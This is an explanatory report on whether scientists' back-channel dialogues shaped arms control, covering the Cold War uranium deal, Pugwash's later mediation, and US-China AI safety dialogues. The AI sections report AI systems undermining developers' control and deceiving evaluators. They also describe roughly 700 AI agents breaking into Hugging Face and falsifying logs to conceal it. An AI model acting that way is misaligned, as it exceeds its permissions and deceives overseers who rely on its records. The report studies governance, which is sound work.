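(0.90 + 26 × 0.007) ÷ 27 ≈ 0.04, or 4%.

Anyone who wanted to use the diluted uranium in a bomb would have to enrich it again, which requires large and expensive plants.

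Mikhailov liked the idea, and Neff published it in the *New York Times* the same month. It won support from officials in the Clinton administration and from Republican senator Pete Domenici. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, from roughly 20,000 warheads, and earned about $17 billion. The diluted uranium supplied about half the fuel used by American nuclear power stations in those two decades.

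The uranium deal is the strongest case for a scientist's influence in this period, because the person who had the idea, the official he gave it to and the month they met are all known. Russia's need for money and American fears of theft explain why both governments wanted to do something about the uranium, but not why they chose this scheme. Someone else might have thought of it later, since the commercial logic was simple, but a delay could have been harmful when the Russian state was at its weakest.

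### Who ended the arms race?

In their account of July 2026, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran credit Gorbachev with ending the Cold War and making huge cuts in nuclear weapons possible. They say only that they and many others helped. The claim is modest, but they are describing their own work and chose which episodes to include.

Many American conservatives instead credit Reagan, arguing that his military build-up, and SDI above all, forced the Soviet Union into a race it could not afford. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, also felt the programme had played some part in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*.

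Podvig's evidence counts heavily against the argument about SDI. The Soviet response cost little extra, because most of its programmes already existed or never got beyond paper studies. He found no sign that Moscow considered trading missiles for limits on SDI, and he concludes that SDI delayed agreement by strengthening the Soviet arms industry. American pressure did not bankrupt the Soviet Union into disarming, though it mattered in other ways, as the Krasnoyarsk radar shows.

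Economic decline is a more serious explanation, but while it gave Soviet leaders a reason to change course, it did not determine when they would or how far they would go. Military spending was a heavy burden, and Gorbachev needed the money for reform. But the Soviet economy had been falling behind since the 1970s, and Brezhnev did not give up thousands of tanks in response. Podvig also finds that moving resources to civilian use became prominent in internal discussions only around 1988, after the INF Treaty.

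The timing of Gorbachev's early disarmament moves best fits the explanation that he acted on his own convictions. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests within five months of taking office, almost a year before American seismologists reached Kazakhstan, and in January 1986 he proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons by 2000. When Jerome Wiesner asked, he said that one nuclear weapon would be enough to deter him.

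Scientists may have helped to form these convictions. Herbert Abrams argues in a review of Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* that Gorbachev's test moratorium and his proposal to abolish nuclear weapons came at least partly from the ideas of scientists and international groups, rather than from the Soviet defence and foreign ministries. This is plausible, since Velikhov was already advising Gorbachev in 1985, but Gorbachev may have chosen him because they already agreed.

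Without Velikhov's American contacts, Gorbachev would probably still have signed the INF Treaty, but he would have found it harder to convince Congress and the American public that the Soviet Union would accept foreign monitors on its territory, because no Soviet government had allowed any near its main nuclear test site before July 1986.

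## What has Pugwash done since the Cold War?

Joseph Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, largely for their work during the Cold War. By then Pugwash was turning to other subjects. Over the next twenty years it arranged meetings between politicians from both sides of divided Kashmir, between Iranian officials and former American officials, and between the Taliban and members of the Afghan government. Researchers can usually find out who attended, but the effects of the meetings are much harder to establish.

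### The 1995 Nobel Peace Prize

The Norwegian Nobel Committee honoured Rotblat and Pugwash equally for their efforts to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in international politics and eventually eliminate them (*Press release*, 1995). The committee also hoped the prize would encourage world leaders to do more.

Pugwash and Joseph Rotblat won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, fifty years after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Pugwash had met in Hiroshima that July, and France and China were still testing nuclear weapons. The Nobel committee's chairman, Francis Sejersted, told reporters that one reason for the prize was "a sort of protest" against testing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Nuclear Scientists Win Nobel for Peace* (1995). The Independent imagined that French diplomats would be bitter about the award and ask who Rotblat was.

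In his *Award ceremony speech*, Sejersted said that Pugwash had "probably played a not insignificant part" in the processes that led to the 1963 test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the 1972 agreements. The claim was cautious, and he offered no evidence for it. All the agreements he named also appear in Pugwash's own history and in Mikhail Millionshchikov's 1972 memorandum. The prize shows that informed outsiders thought well of Pugwash, but it doesn't show that any government would have acted differently without Pugwash.

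### From physicists to politicians

Pugwash members insisted that their work was hardly over after the Nobel Peace Prize, although the prize could reasonably have been seen as a "glorious swan song", as Kreeger wrote in *Nobel Peace Prize Signals New Beginning For Pugwash*. They had begun to discuss population and the environment as well as weapons.

Pugwash's regional meetings brought in party leaders, diplomats and retired soldiers, because a physicist who could help work out how to detect an underground explosion had no special knowledge of who should govern Kashmir. Pugwash now describes itself as a community of scientists, scholars, experts and "current and former policymakers".

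Pugwash remained small. In 2003 it had three full-time staff in four offices, and unpaid officers, according to its history on the Nobel Prize website. A year later a reporter asked whether it might mediate between Nepal's government and Maoist rebels. The Nepali Times' *Pugwash puts Nepal in the limelight* reports that its secretary general, the Italian physicist Paolo Cotta-Ramusino, replied that it might not have the money or the organisation.

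### Kashmir

Pugwash began working on the risk of war between India and Pakistan about two years after both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and it held meetings on Kashmir in Geneva and New Delhi, according to the Daily Times (2004), a Pakistani newspaper. Both countries claim Kashmir, and a military boundary, the Line of Control, divides it between them.

In December 2004 more than 50 people attended a Pugwash meeting on Kashmir in Kathmandu. Rediff's *Track-II meet on Kashmir begins* (2004) lists politicians, former army chiefs, journalists and two leaders of the Hurriyat Conference, an alliance of Kashmiri separatists. Pugwash's *Kathmandu workshop on Jammu and Kashmir and the India-Pakistan Dialogue* (2004) says that party members from the two sides of the Line of Control had not been able to meet in this way for decades. Three committees discussed dialogue among Kashmiris,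 confidence-building, and the next steps towards a settlement. Dawn reported that the conference paper claimed a "general consensus" on four points, including that the dignity and welfare of Kashmir's people came first.

Pugwash held another meeting in Islamabad in March 2006. Omar Abdullah, who led a pro-Indian Kashmiri party, attended on his first visit to Pakistan. Pakistan's ruling circles had long called his family traitors. According to Newsline's *‘Traitors’ No More?*, he and the other participants met President Pervez Musharraf, and the foreign minister hosted a dinner where Pakistani experts and pro-Indian Kashmiris argued.

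Participants therefore had direct access to a head of state, but the two governments had already begun to change their policies. By the time of the Kathmandu meeting, a ceasefire had lasted a year, and Musharraf had dropped his demand for a referendum on Kashmir's future, as YaleGlobal (2004) noted. Both governments helped arrange the meeting. The talks look more like a result of better relations than a cause of them.

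British Pugwash says its meetings between Indians and Pakistanis "promoted progress on Kashmir". That is plausible if progress means contact between people who had been unable to meet. The dispute remains unresolved, and in May 2025 the two countries fought for several days.

### Iran

The United States and Iran have had no diplomatic relations since 1980. In 2008 Pugwash held four meetings, three in the Netherlands and one in Vienna, where serving Iranian officials met former American officials. USIP's *Track II Diplomacy* lists Iran's nuclear programme among the subjects.

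Scoop published a leaked American diplomatic cable describing the meeting in The Hague on 2 and 3 August. The Iranians invited included a principal adviser to President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, the ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and two deputies of the chief nuclear negotiator. The American participants included William Perry, a former defence secretary, Rush Holt, a serving congressman, and Mark Fitzpatrick, a retired diplomat, who later described the meeting to a US official in London.

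The cable is good evidence for part of the third link because it shows that an account of the talks reached the American government, but it does not show that anyone senior acted on it. Perry also advised Barack Obama's presidential campaign. Jeffrey Boutwell, Pugwash's executive director, told VOA that the organisers had neither sought nor received American approval, and that the talks had clarified each side's position in case Obama's officials wanted direct talks.

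Pugwash has continued to hold consultations, including a meeting of 21 people from eight countries in Paris in December 2012. Pugwash's *The Iranian Nuclear Debate* (2013) summarises their case for negotiating at once instead of waiting for Iran's 2013 elections. At a 2013 meeting in Washington, participants compared the terms of possible deals, including a model framework that Pugwash (2014) attached to its report.

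In July 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. According to Informed Comment (2015), Iran's former foreign minister, Ali Akbar Salehi, said that secret talks between Tehran and Washington had begun at least two years before Hassan Rouhani became president in 2013. If he was right, the two governments were already in contact when the Paris group urged them to negotiate.

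Slim describes an American-Iranian dialogue, separate from Pugwash's, that the Rockefeller Brothers Fund paid for and that met 14 times between 2002 and 2008. An American official who understood Iran's position better in 2009 could have gained that understanding from either group. To credit Pugwash with a part in the agreement, one would need to find a provision that first appeared in its framework and that official negotiators then took up.

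### Afghanistan

Pugwash brought Taliban delegates and Afghan government figures together in Qatar on 2 and 3 May 2015, while the two sides were at war. About 40 people attended, including United Nations representatives. Sher Mohammad Abbas Stanekzai led the eight Taliban delegates, according to RFE/RL's *No Progress At Taliban-Afghan Talks*.

The participants agreed that the Taliban should have a political office in Doha, Qatar's capital, where negotiations could take place. The Taliban had briefly opened one in 2013, but it caused a dispute and the Afghan government opposed it. Both sides also accepted that the Afghan constitution was open to discussion, which the government had previously refused to consider. None of this was binding, according to Nordland's New York Times report *Afghanistan* (2015). The two sides could not agree on a ceasefire, because the Taliban would not stop fighting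 while foreign troops remained.

The Taliban announced the talks and named those attending, according to News Sniffer's *Afghan and Taliban Representatives Meet in Qatar*. Earlier meetings, including some organised by Pugwash, were secret, and both sides routinely denied discussing peace.

Doha later became the main site of negotiations, but Pugwash deserves little credit for that. The Taliban already had representatives there, and Qatar's foreign ministry hosted the 2015 meeting. In February 2020 the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban in Doha without the Afghan government. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, before the Afghan sides had reached a settlement.

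### Why results are harder to trace

The black box proposal of 1962 was specific enough to recognise in Nikita Khrushchev's letter to Kennedy. A statement that the welfare of Kashmiris comes first is too general to trace, since an official could have got it almost anywhere.

The presence of officials makes the third link easier to establish but the second harder. An Iranian nuclear negotiator can report to his superiors as soon as he gets home. But he also arrives with his government's position, so if he says something new, it may reflect a change his government made before the meeting.

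Historians have fewer records of these later talks, too. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, lists the privacy of the conferences and the organisation's complex structure among the obstacles to research. Pugwash does not identify who made which argument in its reports of its consultations. Soviet party archives opened after the state collapsed, but the governments involved in the later talks have released little. The cable about the Hague meeting is available only because someone leaked it.

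### Has Pugwash lost its access or its purpose?

*Pugwash and the Bomb* (Spencer, 2007) argues that Pugwash's Russian members lost influence after Mikhail Gorbachev left office, when economic and ethnic struggles took priority. Spencer was a long-standing Canadian member and had no obvious reason to belittle the organisation. Her account fits Matthew Evangelista's finding that activists in Moscow lost influence as the state opened up. Spencer also knew of no independent proof that Pugwash had influenced most of the treaties on Millionshchikov's list, though she thought there was abundant evidence that it had influenced the ABM Treaty.

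Pugwash may also no longer be needed, because people from rival countries now have many other ways to talk. *Pugwash… The Contemporary Relevance Of The 1995 Nobel Peace Prize* (2013), a post published by the Russian International Affairs Council, places its origins in a time before the internet and public diplomacy.

Members reply that few of those ways offer private discussion among people who can reach their governments. In a 2025 article for Rethinking Security, members wrote that Pugwash's off-the-record meetings provide channels "to the highest levels of government". The talks with Iranians and Kashmiris support their point about access, but the failures under Brezhnev showed that access was never enough by itself.

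### New leaders and the Hiroshima conference

In 2024 Pugwash replaced its two most senior officers. Hussain Al-Shahristani, an Iraqi nuclear scientist whom Saddam Hussein had imprisoned, succeeded the Brazilian diplomat Sergio Duarte as president. Karen Hallberg, an Argentine physicist, became secretary general after Cotta-Ramusino's 22 years in the post.

Pugwash has held a large conference every three years on average since 2007, although it says it holds one every 18 to 24 months. The 57th met in October 2007 and the 63rd in November 2025, eight years after the previous one in Astana in 2017.

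Pugwash's 63rd conference brought 180 people from 40 countries to Hiroshima, according to British Pugwash (2026). The programme (Pugwash, 2025) lists public sessions on nuclear disarmament and closed ones on regional conflicts. Ehud Olmert, a former Israeli prime minister, shared a session with Nasser Al-Kidwa, a former Palestinian foreign minister. Iran's deputy foreign minister and a former Israeli deputy national security adviser spoke in separate sessions on the same morning, five months after their countries had been at war. A Pugwash delegation had visited Tehran in May 2025, the month before Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities.

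Pugwash depends on foundations, governments and individual donors. The Hiroshima conference had more than twenty sponsors, including the city, a German political foundation and the MacArthur Foundation. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *Canadian Pugwash in Hiroshima* notes that Jennifer Simons, whose foundation was a major funder, also spoke at the conference and sits on Pugwash's governing council. Having many sponsors reduces the risk that one of them will want as much say as Cyrus Eaton did.

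### Russia and the war in Ukraine

Pugwash kept its ties with Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. At its Hiroshima conference, Pavlo Klimkin, a former Ukrainian foreign minister, and Sergey Oznobishchev, from a Moscow research institute, took part in the same session on European security.

A month earlier Hallberg and Al-Shahristani had travelled to Moscow and St Petersburg at the invitation of the Russian Pugwash Committee and the Russian Academy of Sciences. Pugwash's *Secretary General events in China, Russia, and US* (2025) records that they met Sergey Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, and the heads of the Academy and the Kurchatov Institute, a state nuclear research centre. In March 2026 Hallberg returned to speak at a conference on non-proliferation.

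In her *Address to the Moscow Conference on Non-Proliferation* (2026), Hallberg criticised the use of force and warned about wars involving nuclear-armed states, but did not mention Ukraine. Critics could say she left it out in exchange for the invitation. Her defenders could answer that Russian officials would have stopped listening if she had condemned their war in Moscow. As in the quarrel over Andrei Sakharov, Pugwash had to decide how much to leave unsaid to stay in contact with a government.

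### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump at first welcomed the idea, according to Hallberg, but *No More New START* (Acheson, 2026) says his government never formally answered. The US government wanted talks that included China.

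Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, names the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal as key obstacles to an extension. British Pugwash thinks China probably passed 600 warheads in 2025. In May 2026 a conference to review the NPT ended without agreement. The United States is also planning Golden Dome, a nationwide missile defence that the ABM Treaty would have prohibited.

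Perry World House doubts that the Cold War model of arms control can work for three major nuclear powers. This is a problem for Pugwash too, because its most useful contacts were between Americans and Soviets, and China stayed away after 1960. Hallberg met a senior Chinese legislator in September 2025, but none of the plenary speakers at Hiroshima came from an institution in China.

In Moscow, Hallberg proposed that the United States and Russia each promise to respect New START's limits for a year. Russia had already made that offer, and the Deep Cuts Commission's *On Expiration of New START and Imperative for Enduring Nuclear Restraint* (2026), a statement by American, European and Russian experts, also calls for restraint. If the two governments agreed, it would be very hard to show that they did so because of Pugwash.

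Hallberg also said that Pugwash had "played a key role" in discussions of the arms treaties of the past fifty years. That claim goes well beyond the "useful background roles" described in Pugwash's own history, and she gave no evidence for it.

So far in 2026, Pugwash has worked mainly through small meetings. In June, it helped organise a workshop on the effects of nuclear war. In July, twenty specialists met in Rome to discuss AI and nuclear weapons, and twelve experts helped plan a project on European security.

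## What have scientists' dialogues on AI safety produced so far?

American and Chinese experts now meet unofficially to discuss AI, much as American and Soviet scientists met to discuss nuclear weapons. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought together computer scientists and policy specialists since 2023. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a separate dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Participants in both have published specific proposals. The two governments have taken a few similar steps, but so far there is little public evidence that the proposals led to them.

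### Who meets at IDAIS

Four computer scientists convened the first IDAIS meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded the Safe AI Forum, which supports the meetings. IDAIS says the forum takes no money from companies' AI laboratories but does not say who funds it.

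| Meeting | Date | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | A ban on developing AI systems with certain dangerous abilities |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Compulsory testing and monitoring, limits that others can verify, systems designed to be safe from the start |

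As of July 2026, IDAIS listed no meeting after Shanghai. It listed 20 signatories for the Oxford statement, 25 for Beijing and 33 for Venice. Eleven people signed all three, so IDAIS, like Pugwash, has a small core of regulars.

Some participants are not scientists. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed the statements in Beijing and Venice and attended the meeting in Shanghai. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed in Venice, as did an official from Singapore's digital technology regulator. Some signatories worked for companies that the statements were meant to restrain. Zhang Peng, the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed in Beijing. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the American company Anthropic, signed in Venice.

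### How the requests became more specific

The Oxford statement warned that uncontrolled development of advanced AI could pose unacceptable risks and called for coordinated research and regulation, but a government could agree with all of this without changing anything.

Five months later, in Beijing, the scientists proposed "red lines" that no developer should cross. They wanted to prohibit systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks. They cited the Cold War as a precedent, writing that coordination among scientists and governments had "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". That claim is stronger than the evidence on the scientists' contribution supports.

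According to the text of the Venice statement in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, developers would have to show the authorities in their own country that a system would not cross red lines such as those agreed in Beijing. The burden of proof would therefore fall on the developer, and a regulator could act without first catching a company breaking the rules. Countries could enforce common standards by closing their markets to products that did not meet them. The statement also asked for incident reporting and an international body to coordinate the work.

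In their statement from the Shanghai meeting, the scientists said, with examples, that some AI systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their developers' attempts to control them. They asked governments to require rigorous evaluations, "red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and monitoring before and after release. They now wanted the red lines to be "verifiable", with an international body to coordinate the checking.

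The requests had moved from a general warning to a list of prohibited abilities, and then to a way of enforcing the list. The hardest part still remains, which is for experts in different countries to agree on a test for whether a system "seeks power". They need that test before anyone can verify that a system does not.

### Proposals from the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue concentrates on military risks. In September 2026 two of its participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, published recommendations shortly before a meeting between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report, describes their concern that an AI system might interfere with the network through which a country's leaders control their nuclear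 weapons. Those leaders could have only minutes to decide whether the rival government had ordered an attack, when in fact the system had malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or come under someone else's control.

Sisson proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or its most important infrastructure. The victim of such an attack would then have less reason to wonder whether a machine had acted alone, though the rule would not prevent the attack itself.

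Jiang proposed red lines against letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attack nuclear command systems, along with protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wanted both countries to define "meaningful human control" the same way, because each could otherwise use the phrase to justify a different amount of autonomy. For example, one army might require an officer to approve every target, while another might only require an officer to switch the system on.

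Finally, Jiang asked for a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive system might detect suspicious activity on a network and respond automatically. The other country might take the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone had found out what happened. With a hotline, the first government could say the action was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating.

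It is unclear whether anyone would answer Jiang's hotline. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused to take American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. She argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the Americans until the top leaders have decided on a response, which can take days. The hotline is meant for exchanges that might last minutes, so it would be little use unless Beijing allowed fairly junior officers to reply on their own authority.

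### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Lora Saalman of SIPRI considered this an important point of agreement, but she wrote in February 2026 that both countries showed signs of building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. The statement does not prevent that, because a computer could judge whether an attack was under way and recommend a response, and a human would still make the decision.

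US and Chinese officials held talks on AI in May 2024. Xiao Qian (2026) recounts in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that they did not hold another round for more than two years. Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

In September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue through which the countries could notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Washington that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using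 Trump's preferred term for AI, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". It said the next exchange would take place by November.

Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that these arrangements do not restrain either country's AI development and have no means of enforcement or verification. She therefore classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and misunderstanding, rather than as arms control.

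Even the incident channel was little more than an intention at that point. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested they might include cases such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

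### The November exchange

On 10 November, Bessent said the coming talks would cover a direct alert channel for serious incidents and exchanging methods for testing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said their countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

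In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent describes an understanding that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the Shenzhen talks included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained which operations count as major, what a human would have to do, or how anyone would monitor compliance.

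The working exchange that the White House had announced in September was separate from the leaders' meeting. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that officials had set the exchange for 27 November and were preparing for it within the trade talks. On 24 November the Chinese outlet Caixin still described it as planned for that month. It is unclear whether it took place on the 27th, or what it achieved if it did.

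### Did the proposals reach the two governments?

The first of the four links is easy to establish because the scientists published their ideas with dates and names. The second hardly applies to IDAIS, because Chinese and Western scientists convened it together, and people who sign a statement on AI risk were probably worried about the subject before they came. No Chinese participant is publicly known to have first opposed the red lines and later argued for them, as Millionshchikov seems to have done with limits on missile defence.

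Most of the evidence for the third link comes from the organisers. IDAIS says that its members met senior Chinese officials in Beijing and again in Shanghai, where they also met technology executives, and that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". The meetings are believable, since Fu Ying and other participants knew the Chinese government well. But IDAIS does not name the officials or say what they did afterwards, and it is easy for a host to praise a statement. The scientists also presented their statement to policymakers in Venice, though IDAIS names few of those policymakers.

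Reuters says the work of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue "helps inform official discussions". This may well be right, but Reuters does not say which officials used the work or what they used it for.

Xiao makes the more modest claim that experts at IDAIS and in a growing number of Track II dialogues are already discussing many of the technical issues, and that the main obstacles are now political. She is well placed to know, but she also has a stake in the dialogues, because she is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that runs the one with Brookings and deputy dean of an institute whose director, Xue Lan, signed two of the IDAIS statements.

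Private Americans can reach the top of the Chinese government to talk about AI. On 23 October 2026 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, discussed AI governance with John Thornton, a co-chair of the Asia Society's trustees, and the columnist Thomas Friedman, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Xinhua's account does not connect the conversation to IDAIS or the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, so it shows only that such access exists.

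### Did they change a decision?

The dialogues began early enough to have influenced the 2024 statement. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had been running for five years by then, which gave experts in both countries plenty of time to brief their governments about AI and nuclear weapons. The Venice meeting of IDAIS ended only two months before the statement, but it dealt mainly with the safety of advanced AI systems in general.

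However, the governments also had their own reasons to agree. Few leaders would want a machine to decide whether to start a nuclear war, and the promise required them to give up almost nothing. China had already warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could lead to miscalculation and upset strategic stability. That was two years before IDAIS existed, though two years after the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue began. The influence that can be traced between the official statement and Jiang's 2026 proposals is from the statement to the proposals, because his red line on nuclear weapons builds on what Biden and Xi had said.

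Jiang published his call for a hotline in September 2026, the same month the governments agreed to an incident channel. But the papers came out too late to be the source of the dialogue, which Trump and Xi had approved in May. American officials were also preparing their own proposal for notifying incidents at about that time. Jiang or other participants might have suggested the idea privately much earlier, but only the governments' internal documents could show whether they did.

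Events had given both governments a reason to want a channel. In July, during a cybersecurity exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent that breaks into a company in its own country could just as easily break into one abroad. Officials who had read about the incident could see for themselves that they might one day have to explain something similar to Beijing.

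The channel the governments announced also differs from the one Jiang wanted, which would have linked the two armed forces. The Treasury and a Chinese vice premier responsible for trade negotiated it. A trade official may be able to report that a company has lost control of an agent, but would find it harder to explain what a military system had done. If the governments did take the idea from the dialogue, they changed its main purpose.

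The closest match is between Xiao's article of 31 August and Bessent's agenda of 10 November. Xiao had suggested that the two countries compare methods of evaluating AI models and name emergency contacts for AI incidents. Bessent's agenda included methods for testing models and an alert channel. But Xiao had complained that Beijing had not published an agenda and was leaving Washington to shape one, so the items on Bessent's list probably came from the American side. American participants in the dialogues could have proposed them, but so could officials who already worked on testing.

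Other advice had no effect. Xiao had urged both governments to avoid new technology restrictions just before a round of talks, but on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.

The Shenzhen understanding also resembles what Sisson and Jiang had proposed two months earlier. The governments adopted the easy part, agreeing that humans should stay involved, but as far as is publicly known they left out the shared definition that Jiang thought was needed to stop each side from interpreting the words as it liked.

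IDAIS's largest request, an international body to set standards and check compliance, has made the least progress. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China says it wants the United Nations to have a central role. But the consultations before a UN dialogue on AI governance suggest that governments' priorities differ from the scientists'. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that governments were the only group to put building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

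The public evidence that these dialogues influenced governments is less direct than Khrushchev's letter telling Kennedy about the black boxes, which named the conference that had proposed them. The official texts on AI are recent, and the internal ones are not public. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue is more likely to have had some influence, because it is older and its subject is closer to what the governments have agreed. But even without it, both governments would probably have agreed to human control of nuclear weapons and to some kind of incident channel.

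### Have AI companies responded?

IDAIS could reach companies more directly than governments because some company leaders attended its meetings. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, signed the Venice statement. In 2026, according to Xiao, he spoke publicly about the need for safety evaluation and responsible release. But so did Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whom IDAIS does not list as a signatory of any of its statements. Tang's remarks are therefore weak evidence of what IDAIS achieved, especially as he may have held these views before the Venice meeting.

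Under the Beijing statement, companies would not build systems that can deceive their creators or carry out cyberattacks. VOA reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, so OpenAI's models could already do something very close to both. IDAIS lists nobody from OpenAI among its signatories.

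## Which conditions of the Cold War contacts hold for AI?

In his 2023 lecture, Evangelista asked what the Soviet-American contacts might teach the United States and China. He was thinking of nuclear weapons and said he had more questions than answers. His questions also apply to AI, and most of the answers are discouraging. The main grounds for hope are that both countries fear accidents and misuse, and that researchers are developing ways to check what a rival does with its computer chips.

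### Contact and access

Unofficial contacts between Americans and Soviets were rare, so a physicist returning from Moscow could tell Washington things that few others knew. Evangelista notes that Americans and Chinese have far more contact with each other, which makes meetings between arms control scientists less special.

Ties between American and Chinese researchers are especially close in AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that they collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, Americans have worked with China more often than with any other foreign country since 2017. The former American diplomat Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, cites a count of 12 Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West.

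This abundance of dialogues helps ideas spread but makes each dialogue less influential. *Political Problems Facing Governments in Using Scientific Advice* (2008) describes how Pugwash similarly became less visible when East-West relations improved, because there was a wider range of unofficial channels.

Access is harder to judge. Evangelista asks whether Chinese scientists have the privileged access that Soviet scientists had, and whether China's leaders could follow their advice if the security establishment objected. A few participants in the AI dialogues can clearly reach senior officials, and some of their concerns appear in Chinese guidance. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* (The Indian Express) that a national standards committee now lists as risks models that improve themselves or deceive their evaluators. Both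 risks resemble red lines in the IDAIS statement from Beijing, but the committee could have found them in published research, and its guidance is not binding.

Evangelista's second question matters more, but there is no public evidence to answer it. Velikhov's access was valuable because Gorbachev was willing to overrule his military. Access may therefore help people gain influence today, but probably less than it did in Moscow.

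### Parity and cost

By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up enough in long-range missiles to accept limits without committing itself to second place. Evangelista asks whether China would favour restraint without such parity.

The lack of parity between the United States and China in AI limits the influence that contacts between their scientists can have. Chan writes in *China is scared of AI* that the best Chinese models are nearly as powerful as those of Anthropic and OpenAI, but that Chinese companies have limited access to computing power and are trying to close the gap. Kimmel thinks China is racing for nuclear parity because it does not want to negotiate from a weaker position, and he expects the same in AI. Beijing could see a cap on the size of training runs as a way for the United States to keep its lead, much as Moscow would have seen an early ban on MIRV tests.

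Cost also gives the rivals less reason for restraint than it did in the Cold War. Khrushchev remarked in 1960 that "missiles are not cucumbers", because nobody can eat them and a country needs only so many. The Soviet economy was smaller than the American one and in relative decline from the 1970s, whereas Evangelista describes China's as strong and gaining on America's. Limiting missiles saves a government money, but AI can earn money, and Chan reports that Chinese policymakers want to spread it throughout the economy. A government that limits AI may therefore give up growth.

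### Fear and other quarrels

Soviet and American leaders knew that hydrogen bombs could destroy cities. Experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is, and people in the United States and China worry about different risks. Chan writes that American technology leaders fear systems that improve themselves until people lose control. Chinese companies think that point is a long way off, and Chinese officials worry more about political deepfakes, dependence on chatbots and social unrest. He asks why China would slow down to avoid a crisis it does not expect soon.

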